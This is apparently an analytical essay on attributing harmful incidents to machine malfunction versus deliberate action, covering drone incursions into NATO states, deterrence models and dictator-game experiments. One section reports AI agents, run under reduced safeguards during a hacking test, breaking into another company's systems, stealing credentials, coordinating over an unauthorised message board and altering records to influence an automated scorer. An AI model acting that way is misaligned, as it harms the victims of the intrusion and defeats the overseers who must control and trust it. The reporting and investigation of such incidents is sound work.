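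After Russian drones entered Poland in September 2025, Russia said its forces had been attacking Ukraine and had not intended to hit anything in Poland. On 11 September, President Trump said that "it could have been a mistake", and Polish ministers contradicted him within a day. Searchers had recovered the remains of 17 drones, none of them armed, according to Brussels Signal's *Poland rebuffs Trump suggestion that Russian drone incursion a possible accident* (2025). Radio Moldova's *Polish officials deny Russian drones entered by mistake* (2025) cited a German news agency's report that at least one drone had been heading for the airport at Rzeszów, where Western military aid for Ukraine arrives.

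The number of drones is the most common argument for a deliberate attack. Erling (2025) reported in *Poland says Russian drone attack was 'no mistake' after Trump comments* that Sikorski pointed out that 400 drones had crossed into Ukraine on the same night. That makes about 420 in all. If one drone in a hundred strayed into Poland because of a fault in that drone, about four would be expected to do so on such a night, and the chance of 19 or more would be well below one in a million.

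But this calculation assumes that each drone went off course independently. One jammer can push a whole group off course, and so can one wrong coordinate that a technician copies into twenty route files. In either case, the 19 breaches would amount to a single accident. The lack of warheads is also ambiguous. Unarmed drones would suit a test of NATO's reactions, which Sikorski later said the Kremlin wanted, but armies also send decoys with armed drones to draw fire.

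Flight paths would be better evidence. Drones that a jammer had pushed off course might wander or all shift the same way, whereas drones sent to Rzeszów would turn towards it. The air forces that tracked the drones had the data to tell the difference, so their conclusion deserves some weight, but anyone else would need the tracks to check it.

Poland's digital affairs minister said that every word questioning whether the drone incursion was deliberate supported Russian disinformation, according to EBU Spotlight's *Disinformation floods social media as Russian drones invade Polish airspace*. False stories about a Ukrainian provocation were circulating, but his statement also applied to people who asked in good faith whether jamming was the cause.

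Six months later, stray drones reached NATO countries again, this time Ukrainian ones, as Ukraine attacked Russian oil ports on the Baltic Sea, some of them close to the Estonian and Finnish borders. Within about 48 hours in March 2026, one drone came down in Lithuania, one exploded in Latvia and one hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). On 29 March, a Ukrainian drone crashed in Finland with an unexploded warhead, as Ta Nea's *Συναγερμός σε Εσθονία και Λετονία* (2026) reported. None of the four drones injured anyone.

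Ukraine apologised to Finland, and Estonia's foreign minister said that the drone that hit the power station had not been aimed at Estonia. Officials blamed Russian electronic warfare, which can jam satellite-navigation signals or replace them with false ones. They also suspected other causes, because some flights covered up to 1,000 kilometres and a small navigational error grows over that distance.

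Nobody outside Russia could say whether its operators were steering drones into NATO countries or only defending the ports. Ukraine's foreign ministry says Russia is steering them there deliberately, according to The Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine's strikes inside Russia became a headache for its NATO allies* (2026). Military Times considered the matter unclear in March. The same false signal could serve either aim, so a recovered drone might contain proof of interference without showing why the operators interfered.

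In May, drones entered Latvia and hit empty fuel tanks. Latvian officials avoided confirming the drones' origin for several days, although they reportedly had the evidence. The defence minister resigned over the affair, and the prime minister resigned when she lost her majority, according to KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*. On 19 May, a Romanian fighter shot down a drone over Estonia. That day, Russia's foreign intelligence service claimed, without offering proof, that Ukraine was launching attacks from Latvia, and threatened Latvian "decision-making centers".

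On 27 November, Latvia sent an interceptor after an intruding drone but did not establish where the drone had come from or whether anything had destroyed it (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). By early December, Estonia had counted 39 entries into its airspace by Ukrainian drones, on 12 days (Daily Baltic, 2026, *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times*). Ukraine told Estonia that it had not deliberately routed drones through Estonian airspace. The defence minister said that the surviving parts gave no evidence to the contrary, and listed human and technical errors in setting the routes among the possible causes.

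Estonia recorded twice as many drone entries into its airspace as Poland had, some by drones carrying explosives, and treated them as accidents. The main difference was who owned the drones. Ukraine depends on Estonia's support and has no reason to attack its power stations, whereas Russia might learn something from testing Polish defences. This reasoning about motive is sensible, but it isn't based on evidence from the drones. Moscow accuses Kyiv of using NATO airspace as cover for its attacks. If a Ukrainian planner did route drones through Estonia to avoid Russian air defences, Estonia's trust in its ally would make that harder to notice.

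### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, disclosed that an intruder had accessed some of its internal datasets and taken several of its credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system that carried out many thousands of actions over a weekend. The company had found no tampering with its public models. It reported the attack to the police, but did not know which AI model powered the agents or who ran them.

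The next day, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were misbehaving inside the company's own network during a test of their hacking abilities. Nothing yet connected those agents with Hugging Face. On 20 July, the staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside account. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the intrusion. Its investigators had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server, according to OpenAI's technical report.

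OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. If a journalist had asked four days earlier whether its agents were responsible, a spokesman could honestly have said that he knew of no involvement. Like Ukraine with the missile in Przewodów, OpenAI did not know what its own system had done.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the cause as "dangerous actions that no human directed". No evidence contradicts this, but it is only part of the explanation. OpenAI had reduced the agents' safeguards for the test, and some of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately but had found a way to exchange messages, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks they discussed.

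Staff had also seen warnings. In late May, one team noticed agents communicating and reaching the internet. In early July, after the agents' activity caused an outage, the security team closed some of the gaps and testing resumed. The leaders handling that problem did not know what the first team had seen. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on them. In the terms used for the depot strike, the causes were a setting and an interaction between systems. Calling the incident a "malfunction" would understate people's responsibility, since they had chosen the conditions and had some notice of the danger.

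OpenAI invited outside researchers to examine the agents' behaviour. Two came from METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to keep such systems under control. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the agents were seeking the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked.

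The researchers had far better access than Pakistan or Ukraine got, including about 1,300 records of what individual agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI did not pay them for the review, although it gave them free use of its models. But they spent only six days at the company, which chose the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their text. They wrote that, except where they noted it, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Their review did not cover OpenAI's response or the earlier incidents in training, so they could not check whether managers had ignored warnings.

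Agents had tampered with parts of about 7 percent of the records the researchers evaluated, because the agents believed the scorer would read them. The alterations the researchers saw were small. There was also too much material for the three researchers to read, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

### What Hugging Face could have learned alone

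Hugging Face could have established a good deal without OpenAI's records. It used a log of more than 17,000 events to work out what the intruder had touched and that software, not a person, was doing the work. It also suspected that the agents were running on a tool built for security research, and the name of the OpenAI server gave it a lead on the owner.

That name was a lead but not proof, because an intruder who wanted to incriminate OpenAI could have left it on purpose, or broken into OpenAI first and attacked from there. The matching credentials were much stronger evidence, and finding them required both companies. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Hugging Face would have had to rely on the police to obtain OpenAI's files.

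The cause would have been harder to establish, because a criminal who told a group of agents to steal the same datasets might have left similar traces on Hugging Face's servers. To tell the difference, an investigator needs the agents' instructions and the record of their reasoning, and OpenAI held both. METR has since called for outside investigators to examine a company's training too, to see whether it rewarded the behaviour. A full inquiry of that kind could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

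### The cases side by side

In the table, an account counts as accepted when the main parties publicly agreed on it. Where they agreed only on whose system was involved, the table lists the time for that agreement separately.

| Case | Stated cause | Who held the evidence | Time to an accepted account | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RQ-170, 2011 | Loss of control (US); electronic attack or shoot-down (Iran) | Iran had the aircraft, the US its control records | Never | Iran displayed the drone; the US considered destroying it |
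| Flight 752, 2020 | Mechanical fault, then human error | Iran had the firing records; Ukrainian investigators saw wreckage | Three days for who fired; Ukraine still disputed why in 2021 | Protests in Iran; Ukraine rejected the findings |
| BrahMos, 2022 | Technical malfunction, then officers' mistakes | India had the launch records, Pakistan the flight track | India owned up in two days; its final explanation took five and a half months | Pakistan rejected the first statement; India dismissed three officers |
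| Przewodów, 2022 | Suspected Russian attack, then a stray Ukrainian interceptor | Poland had the wreckage, Ukraine the launch records | One day for Poland and NATO; Ukraine had not fully accepted it by September 2023 | Poland summoned Russia's ambassador, then called it an accident |
| Drones in Poland, 2025 | Deliberate attack (Poland); no intent to hit Poland (Russia) | Poland and NATO had tracks and wreckage, Russia the planned routes | Never | NATO shot drones down; the UN Security Council met |
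| Drones in Finland and the Baltic states, 2026 | Russian interference or route errors | The host countries had wreckage, Ukraine the routes, Russia its jamming records | Often days for the owner; the cause was still open in December | Ukraine apologised; Latvia's government fell |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Agents acting without orders | Hugging Face had its logs, OpenAI the instructions and reasoning | Five days after disclosure for the owner; about six weeks for a detailed cause | The companies investigated together; OpenAI stopped the tests |

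None of these victims responded with a military attack on the party it blamed. The list is a poor sample, however, so it is only weak evidence that governments are patient when the cause is uncertain. These incidents are well documented partly because they ended quietly enough for people to investigate and publish. Secret retaliation, or a clash in which both sides kept their records closed, would be much harder to find.

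Successful lies are even harder to find because they are recorded as accidents. Iran's false account of Flight 752 is on the list only because Iran withdrew it. If India had ordered the BrahMos launch and kept that secret, its row in the table could look the same. No public evidence suggests that it did, but these cases can't be used to estimate how often the malfunction excuse works.

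## How the excuse changes the reward for cheating

A government considering breaking a human-control rule has to weigh the gain against the risk of punishment. If victims can't tell a violation from a fault, that risk depends partly on how often everybody else's machines fail, which the government may not control. Simple arithmetic with invented numbers shows how those failures affect the risk.

### When an incident is worth punishing

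Suppose that 100 governments run autonomous patrol boats under the same rule. Let v be the chance that any one of them is a violator, a the chance that a violator's boats cause an incident in a given year, and m the same chance for a government that keeps the rule. When a boat sinks somebody's ship and everyone knows whose boat it was, the chance that the owner is a violator is:

va / (va + (1 − v)m)

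If v is 0.2 and a is 0.10, 20 of the 100 governments are violators, and about two of them will have an incident this year. If m is 0.02, an average of 1.6 of the 80 compliant governments will too. Violators then account for 2 of every 3.6 incidents, so the chance of guilt is 0.56. If m is 0.10, about eight compliant governments will have incidents, and the chance of guilt is 0.20. That is the same as before the ship sank, because an incident is not evidence of guilt when violators and compliant governments have incidents equally often.

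Guilt here means being a violator. It doesn't mean that somebody ordered this particular sinking, because a violator's boats can break down too.

The victim has to decide whether a 0.56 chance of guilt is enough to justify punishment. Let B be what it gains by punishing a violator, such as fewer violations in later years, and C what it loses by punishing an innocent party, such as a trading partner. On average, punishment benefits the victim when the chance of guilt is above a threshold T = C / (B + C). If B and C are equal, T is 0.5, so the victim punishes when m is 0.02 but not when m is 0.10. If C is three times B, T is 0.75 and the owner escapes punishment in both cases. Demanding an inspection does much less harm to an innocent party, so its threshold might be 0.1, which would let the victim demand one in both cases.

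The same formula shows how common cheating can become before victims start to punish. Setting the chance of guilt equal to T gives v = Tm / (Tm + (1 − T)a). With a at 0.10 and T at 0.5:

| Yearly chance of an incident for a compliant government (m) | Chance of guilt after an incident, if v is 0.2 | What the victim does | Share of governments that can cheat before punishment starts |
|---|---|---|---|
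| 0.02 | 0.56 | Punishes | One in six |
| 0.05 | 0.33 | Lets it go | One in three |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | Lets it go | One in two |

### What cheating costs

Punishment deters cheating only if cheating makes punishment more likely. Suppose m is 0.02 and the victim punishes after every incident. A violator then has a 10 percent chance of being punished each year. It would still have a 2 percent chance if it kept the rule, because the victim also punishes owners whose boats really malfunctioned. Cheating therefore raises the chance of punishment by 8 percentage points. If a punishment costs $100 million in lost trade, cheating costs an extra $8 million a year on average, so a government that expects to gain $5 million from cheating will keep the rule.

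When m is 0.10, the victim doesn't punish, so the government can cheat and keep the full $5 million. If an angry victim ignored the threshold and punished everyone, it still wouldn't deter cheating, because compliant governments would be punished as often as violators.

This example exaggerates the effect because it holds a at 0.10 while m rises, which assumes that violators' boats are less faulty than everyone else's. If all the boats are equally faulty and violators also cause deliberate incidents in about 8 percent of years, a rises to about 0.18 when m rises to 0.10. The chance of guilt is then 0.31, and a little over a third of governments could cheat before the victim punished anyone. The owner still escapes punishment, but by a smaller margin, and a victim that punished everyone would again deter some cheating.

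### Why the excuse wears out

The more governments cheat, the less the excuse protects each of them. When m is 0.02 and fewer than one government in six cheats, victims don't punish incidents, so more governments start cheating. Once the share passes one in six, victims start to punish, and a government that hoped to gain $5 million by cheating stops. The share of violators should therefore hover around one in six. No violator has much reason to hold back for the sake of the others, since one more cheat among 100 governments barely changes v. When victims do punish, they also punish compliant governments for real malfunctions.

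A single violator can also use the excuse too often. Suppose m is 0.05. The chance of guilt is 0.33 after one incident, 0.50 after a second, and 0.67 after a third. The victim would start to punish after the second incident. But this assumes the incidents are independent. One bad map file copied to a whole fleet could sink three ships in a month, and an honest government would then seem to have lied repeatedly.

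The excuse lasts longest where honest owners' systems fail as often as violators' systems cause harm. No number of incidents can then show who is cheating, and punishing the owners of the systems involved gives nobody a reason to stop cheating.

### What a violator would want

We can infer from the formula that several things would help a violator, but the cases described earlier don't show that any government acts on these inferences.

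A violator would want its machines to have a reputation for breaking down. It could skip tests, buy cheap navigation units or refuse to publish its reliability figures. But boats that really were unreliable would also fail in a war, and the navy would object. The violator would do better to own good boats that outsiders think are bad, though it may be hard to keep up that reputation while selling them abroad.

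A violator would also want records to be scarce. If the victim finds evidence that is nine times as likely to turn up when the owner is a violator, the chance of guilt rises from 0.20 to 0.69, with m at 0.10. A violator can prevent this by keeping no logs, and if nobody else keeps logs either, their absence is not evidence of guilt. But if most compliant governments keep logs, a missing log does count as evidence. If nine in ten compliant governments can produce a log and only one in ten violators can, a missing log also raises the chance of guilt to 0.69.

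Other parties' accidents also make the excuse more believable, because victims estimate m from everyone's record. Estonia counted 39 entries by Ukrainian drones in 2026 and treated them as accidents. After that, officials may more readily believe that the next drone also strayed, whoever sent it.

Victims can make this worse by accepting false excuses, because each one they believe makes the next easier to believe. In the example with m at 0.02, 100 governments have about 3.6 incidents a year, two of them caused by violators. If victims record every incident as a malfunction, they will conclude that an honest government has a 3.6 percent chance of an incident each year. They will then put the chance of guilt after the next incident at 0.41 instead of 0.56, and they will not punish.

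### More than one suspect

So far the victim has known whose boat it was. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) examines what happens when the victim doesn't know who attacked. The paper was motivated by cyberattacks, but its mathematics applies to any attack in which the attacker can hide their identity.

In their model, one defender faces several possible attackers. At most one attacker gets an opportunity to attack, and it decides whether to do so. The defender can't see that decision but receives a signal, such as the location of a server or the style of some malicious code, which some attackers are more likely to produce than others. The defender then decides whether to retaliate, and against whom.

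An attacker gains x from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender loses K if somebody attacks it. It gains y by retaliating against the guilty attacker, but gets y − 1, which is a loss, by retaliating against an innocent one. Each player knows its own gains but has only a rough idea of the others'. The defender retaliates when the chance that an attacker is guilty passes 1 − y, so 1 − y works like the threshold T. An attacker attacks when x is larger than the increase in its risk of retaliation, which is the risk if it attacks minus the risk if it does nothing. The 8 percentage points above are one example of this increase.

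The defender can make three kinds of mistake. A false alarm is seeing an attack when there was none. In 2018, the US Democratic National Committee told the FBI that somebody seemed to be trying to break into its voter database, but the supposed intruders were hackers whom the Michigan Democratic Party had hired for a test. A detection failure is missing a real attack. The third mistake is misidentifying the attacker. In 1998, the Pentagon first attributed a series of intrusions to Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, where the attacks appeared to come from. The intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

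An honest malfunction is most like a false alarm. If "attack" means one that somebody ordered, a drone that hits a fuel depot because its navigation drifted only looks like an attack to the victim. If an attacker falsely claims a malfunction and the victim believes it, that is a detection failure. Baliga and colleagues give the example of Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear plant for more than a year. The Iranians could see that the machines were failing, but they blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people, even though nobody had offered them a malfunction excuse.

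The comparison fails in several places, however:

- In the model, a false alarm costs the defender nothing unless it retaliates by mistake. A malfunction kills people, and their families will want someone to answer for it.
- The rate of false alarms is a property of the defender's detectors. The rate of malfunctions depends on the suspect, which decides how much to test its drones and how wide a search area to give them.
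- An attacker in the model either attacks or doesn't. A commander who sets a drone loose beside a border with no time limit has done something in between.
- Retaliating after a false alarm is always a waste. Penalising the owner of a faulty drone might at least make it test the next one.

For policy, the most important difference between false alarms and malfunctions is who controls how often they happen. Baliga and colleagues prove that fewer false alarms always mean fewer attacks, because each signal becomes more incriminating and an attack adds more to the attacker's risk, as in the patrol-boat example. A defender can reduce its false alarms by buying better detectors, but to reduce malfunctions it needs the cooperation of governments that may be planning to use malfunctions as an excuse.

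### How one aggressor shelters the rest

The model's central result is that when one attacker becomes more aggressive, all the others do too. If three equally aggressive countries could each have sent an unmarked boat to ram a ship, and the boat itself gives no clue, the chance that any one of them is guilty is a third. If one of them starts to attack four times as often as each of the others, the chance that it is guilty rises to two thirds, and the chance for each of the others falls to a sixth. The victim will now blame the aggressive country after almost any ambiguous attack, so the other two can attack more safely.

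Baliga and colleagues' model always has a single stable outcome. Countries don't spiral into attacking as much as they can, because suspicion is relative. If all three countries double their attacks, each is still as suspect as before, and the defender is more confident that somebody attacked.

They cite Russian operations as real examples. According to American authorities, Russian military intelligence disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics and used North Korean internet addresses to shift suspicion onto North Korea, already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. This fits the model but is weak evidence for it. Any intruder would rather leave someone else's address than its own, and a few known cases can't show that Russia attacked more because North Korea had a bad reputation.

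The sheltering effect depends on the victim not knowing who owned the machine. If the victim knows the owner and is unsure only of the cause, the effect can reverse. A victim that has just caught one government lying about a malfunction may raise its estimate of v for all governments, and so be less likely to believe the next one that reports a fault. Other countries' violations would then hurt a violator, though their accidents would still help it. This is an inference from the simple formula, and it assumes that victims judge governments as a group rather than each on its own record.

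### When better evidence backfires

Baliga and colleagues prove that some improvements in attribution always deter attacks. One is reducing false alarms. Another is detecting attacks that the defender used to miss, provided it can tell who made them. A third is improving detection across the board, as long as the newly detected attacks are no harder to trace than the rest.

Other improvements can make things worse. In one hypothetical example with invented numbers, Iran is defending itself against Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only when it is more than 75 percent sure who attacked, and it misses a third of each country's attacks. The Israeli attacks it detects all look Israeli, while half the Saudi attacks it detects look Saudi and half look Israeli. Israel uses four fifths of its opportunities to attack, and Saudi Arabia uses half. An attack that looks Israeli is then Israeli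 76 percent of the time, and one that looks Saudi is certain to be Saudi. Iran therefore retaliates in both cases, which keeps the two countries from attacking more.

Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, only 38 percent of the attacks that look Saudi would now be Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after them. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Because some of its attacks look Israeli, Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack came from Israel falls to 62 percent, and it stops retaliating after those as well. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can, even though Iran has become better at detecting attacks.

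Even evidence that is never misleading can backfire. In another example, the United States faces a single attacker, North Korea. An ambiguous alarm goes off after three quarters of attacks and in a quarter of cases with no attack. The United States retaliates only if it is at least 50 percent sure that North Korea attacked, and North Korea gains a third as much from an attack as it would lose from retaliation. In the stable outcome, North Korea takes a quarter of its opportunities to attack, and the United States retaliates after two thirds of the alarms.

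American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Koreans use, and they find it in a quarter of attacks. The United States always retaliates when it finds the snippet. But an alarm without the snippet is now more likely to be false, since a real attack might have left it. At the old rate of attack, the chance that North Korea was guilty after such an alarm would fall from 50 to 40 percent, and the United States would stop retaliating in those cases. A one-in-four chance of being caught isn't enough by itself to deter North Korea, so it attacks more often, until alarms without the snippet are worth retaliating for again. It now attacks at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

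In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga describes the same trap with Russia as the suspect, in which weak evidence persuades people less once they expect better intelligence to have found something stronger.

Investigators of drone strikes could face the same problem. If they learned to recover a target log from one in four ordered strikes, a violator whose drone burned completely could claim that an order would have left a log. The argument would be weak, because investigators would find no log after three in four ordered strikes, but it might bring a doubtful case below the threshold.

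These examples prove that better evidence can backfire, but not that it usually does, because their numbers were chosen to produce that result. The result also depends on attackers knowing what the defender can detect. If attackers don't change their behaviour, extra information can only help the defender.

### Deciding in advance

Punishment can't prevent an attack that has already happened. A victim that decides afterwards whether to punish will therefore weigh the value of punishing this suspect against the risk of a mistake, but ignore the attacks that a firm threat would have prevented, and so punish too little. A government can try to avoid this by announcing a doctrine and penalising commanders who depart from it.

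Baliga and colleagues find that a defender that can commit in advance to how it will retaliate suffers fewer attacks from every attacker. It retaliates more after some signals, but not necessarily after all of them. In their example, a defender that decides after seeing the signal retaliates half the time, whether the evidence is strong or middling. One that commits in advance retaliates three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after middling evidence, because the threat deters enough attacks that middling evidence is now more likely to be a false alarm.

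In *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky therefore recommend that the United States commit itself to hitting back harder when it is clear who attacked and to holding back when it is very unclear. They also recommend concentrating on the adversaries that respond most to threats, which may not be the most aggressive ones. If those adversaries attack less, the others have fewer attackers to hide behind.

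The advice to hold back is weaker against a malfunction excuse. In the main version of the model, an attacker can't choose what evidence it leaves, but a violator often can, by switching off a log or using a drone that burns up. If victims promise never to punish when the evidence is unclear, a violator can escape punishment by making it unclear. A victim could counter this by promising to penalize missing records as well as attacks, but it would then sometimes punish an honest party whose recorder had failed.

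Mild penalties also carry a risk, although a victim needs much less certainty to demand an inspection than to impose a trade embargo. Baliga and colleagues show that adding a weaker weapon can reduce deterrence, because a defender in doubt will use it in cases where it would otherwise have used the stronger one. In the patrol-boat example with m at 0.02, a victim that would have imposed an embargo might settle for an inspection. That may be a good exchange if the inspectors are likely to find the truth, but if the owner can delay them until it has wiped the boat's memory, it faces only the mild penalty.

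### Whether to accuse anyone

A victim may be sure who attacked it and still be better off saying nothing. In *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017) explain why with a model they call the blame game. Player A decides whether to attack, and player B, the victim, decides whether to blame A. The most important factor is whether A is vulnerable, meaning that public blame would hurt it. A may be vulnerable because B can strike back, or because exposure would embarrass A at a bad moment.

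If B blames a vulnerable attacker, it gains g. If it blames one that it can't hurt, it loses C, because it has shown its weakness or provoked a further attack. If it stays silent, it loses n, mostly through public anger at its inaction. A victim that doesn't know whether the attacker is vulnerable should assign blame when the chance that it is exceeds:

(C − n) / (g + C)

For example, if g is 4, C is 6 and n is 1, the victim should speak up when it thinks the attacker is more than 50 percent likely to be vulnerable. If public anger grows and n rises to 3, that threshold falls to 30 percent.

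This helps explain why a malfunction excuse can work even on a victim that doesn't believe it. If the excuse calms enough voters, n falls from 3 back to 1, and a government that was 40 percent sure of hurting the attacker will now keep quiet. This extends the model of Edwards and colleagues, who don't discuss malfunction excuses.

They apply the game to Israel's 2007 bombing of a suspected Syrian reactor. Syria presumably knew who had done it but did not immediately acknowledge the attack or blame Israel. In their reading, Syria couldn't hurt Israel, and accusing Israel without responding would only have made Syria look weak. That is plausible, but nobody measured what Syria stood to lose, and a model with this many adjustable quantities can explain most decisions after the fact.

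The blame game gives little reason to expect that better attribution will stop attacks. An attacker that has nothing to fear from blame will attack whether or not the victim can identify it. The victim does better by making attacks less rewarding or blame more damaging to the attacker. Edwards and colleagues do see a benefit when both sides can attribute attacks well, because a player that can't tell what it is facing may strike first.

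### How many violators to expect

The chance of guilt depends heavily on v, the share of violators, which nobody can observe. The value a victim should assume for v before an incident depends on which side is right in an old dispute about why states break treaties.

The lawyers Chayes and Chayes (1993) argued in *On Compliance* that states generally tend to keep their agreements. Governments don't continually reassess whether a treaty is worth keeping, because that takes time and staff. Once a treaty is in force, officials treat its terms as standing procedure, and anyone who proposes an outright violation has to make a strong case for it. States also negotiate for years to get terms they can accept. Breaches often aren't deliberate. The treaty may be ambiguous, or a government may lack the money or skill to do what it promised.

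They admitted that nobody can prove by counting that states tend to comply with treaties. Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but not Turkey or Jordan, and it isn't obvious how to turn that into a compliance rate. They offered the tendency as a useful assumption, but the opposite view, that states break treaties whenever it suits them, is also an assumption.

In 1996, the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied that a good record of compliance may only mean that the treaties require little. If a treaty requires states to do roughly what they would have done anyway, nearly all will comply and nobody will need to punish anyone. They called an agreement deep if it requires states to act very differently from how they otherwise would. Deep agreements are worth more, but they also give states a reason to cheat, so they need enforcement.

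Both sides could be right about different human-control rules. Under a loose rule, a commander need only choose an area and a type of target, which is little more than most armed forces would do anyway. A strict rule that requires a person to approve every strike could make them lose battles against a faster enemy. Suppose that 5 percent of governments would cheat on the loose rule and 40 percent on the strict one. With a at 0.10 and m at 0.05, the chance of guilt after an incident is about 0.10 under the loose rule and 0.57 under the strict one. After the same sinking, with the same evidence, the victim should therefore offer help under the loose rule and punish under the strict one.

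The malfunction excuse makes the dispute harder to settle. If violators successfully blame their machines, the record will show many accidents and few deliberate breaches, as we would expect if Chayes and Chayes were right.

A violator also has a lot to gain from convincing others that it meant to comply and that its breach was an accident. Chayes and Chayes give the example of the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences. If the Soviet Union had built such defences without a treaty, the United States would have responded with a limited military or political move. If it had built them in breach of the treaty, they expected a hostile reaction "across the board" and lasting damage to relations. A deliberate breach therefore harms the violator much more than an accidental one.

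In a 1988 article on how diplomacy and domestic politics affect each other, the political scientist Robert Putnam distinguished voluntary defection, in which a government breaks a promise because it prefers to, from involuntary defection, in which it can't deliver what it promised. His usual example of involuntary defection was a leader who signs an agreement in good faith and then can't get it through parliament. A government that falsely blames its software is claiming that its defection was involuntary too. Foreign diplomats can check the leader's claim, because parliament votes in public and they can count the votes and talk to the members who rebelled, but they have no such way to check what happened inside a guidance computer.

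If most breaches are involuntary, the natural response is for other states to help the government that failed, for example by offering better navigation units, test facilities or engineers to find the fault. This would be sensible if the government were honest and still useful if it weren't. If the help reduced m from 0.10 to 0.02, the chance of guilt after the next incident would rise from 0.20 to 0.56. A violator could refuse the engineers, but it would then have to explain why it didn't want to fix a fault that had just sunk another party's ship.

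## Whether people cheat more when a machine or chance can be blamed

In the patrol-boat arithmetic, whether people cheat depends on the punishment they expect. But people may also follow a rule because they want to seem fair to others or to themselves, and an excuse can weaken those motives even when nobody could punish them. Economists have tested this in laboratories, mostly with students dividing small sums of money. The excuse in these experiments comes from timers, dice and random overrides instead of a drone that might have malfunctioned.

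### A computer that may have chosen

In 2007, Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Xi Kuang published an experiment on what they called moral wiggle room. One player, called the dictator, divided money with a stranger. The dictator could either give them both 5 or take 6 and leave the stranger 1. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2010) reports that 26 percent of dictators chose selfishly when they had no excuse.

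In another version, a timer ran while the dictator decided. If it ran out, a computer picked one of the two divisions with equal probability, and the stranger never learned whether the dictator or the computer had chosen. Dictators had ample time to decide, but the timer cut off 7 of the 29. Of the 22 who chose for themselves, 12 (55 percent) chose selfishly. Including the computer's choices, 59 percent of the divisions were unfair.

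The dictators who chose selfishly could blame the computer. Those who waited could also tell themselves that they had not chosen, and they still had an even chance of the extra money. Nobody knows what the seven would have chosen, and some may just have been slow. The selfish share of all 29 dictators was 41 percent if all seven preferred the fair division and 66 percent if all seven hoped for the unfair one. Both figures are well above 26 percent, but the sample is small, and a 95 percent confidence interval for the 55 percent figure runs from about 32 to 76 percent.

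The experiment also did not show why the excuse worked. *What's moral wiggle room?* (Fahrenwaldt, tho Pesch and colleagues, 2024) separates three possible reasons: people expect less damage to their reputation, they think the norm of fairness applies less strictly, or they expect to feel less guilty. A government would use a malfunction excuse mainly to protect its reputation. But an officer who lets the software pick the target might feel less guilty even if he expects an inquiry to find out everything.

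### Repeating the test with the same timer

Van der Weele and colleagues suspected that the excuse would matter less if the other player had already done something kind or unkind. In the first game, one player could send money to another. The experimenters tripled the money, and the second player could return two thirds or keep everything. In the second game, the first player could take money from the other, who could then pay to punish them. Half of the 256 participants played with the timer and half without it.

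Having the timer as an excuse made no detectable difference to how often second players returned money or punished thefts, and they let the computer make only 2 of 256 decisions. Van der Weele and colleagues concluded that people's willingness to repay kindness and punish harm is more stable than their generosity to strangers.

Regner, in *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room*, reached the opposite conclusion with a game closer to the original. The first player could take a safe payment of 2 for each player or trust the second player to choose between the original two divisions. Without an excuse, 1 of 16 second players chose selfishly. With the timer, the computer cut off 4 of 24, and 8 of the remaining 20 chose selfishly. In another version, a computer randomly overrode half of all choices, and 6 of 16 second players chose selfishly.

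These groups are small, and the 1 in 16 may partly be luck. When the participants swapped roles and played again, 3 of 16 chose selfishly when they had no excuse. The studies also used different payoffs, so it isn't clear why their results differ. Van der Weele and colleagues' trust game involved a larger sum, 20 to 40 units worth €0.15 each, and the selfish player gained exactly what the other lost.

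A larger study suggests that people differ widely around the average. The preprint *Wigglers and the Willing* describes an experiment with 650 people in Colombia and the United States, and follow-ups with another 641. Each participant made choices with and without plausible deniability, so the researchers could see who changed their behaviour. A sizeable minority exploited the excuse, but the sums involved were small. About a third made the same choice with or without an excuse, and even when they were dividing money between two other people.

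The 2007 paper also found that people avoid learning whether their choice will hurt someone, and the evidence for that result is less mixed than the evidence above. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed the result under stricter anonymity. But their experiment has little bearing on blaming a machine, because a person who avoids learning the consequences of an act has still carried it out.

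### When chance causes more of the unfair results

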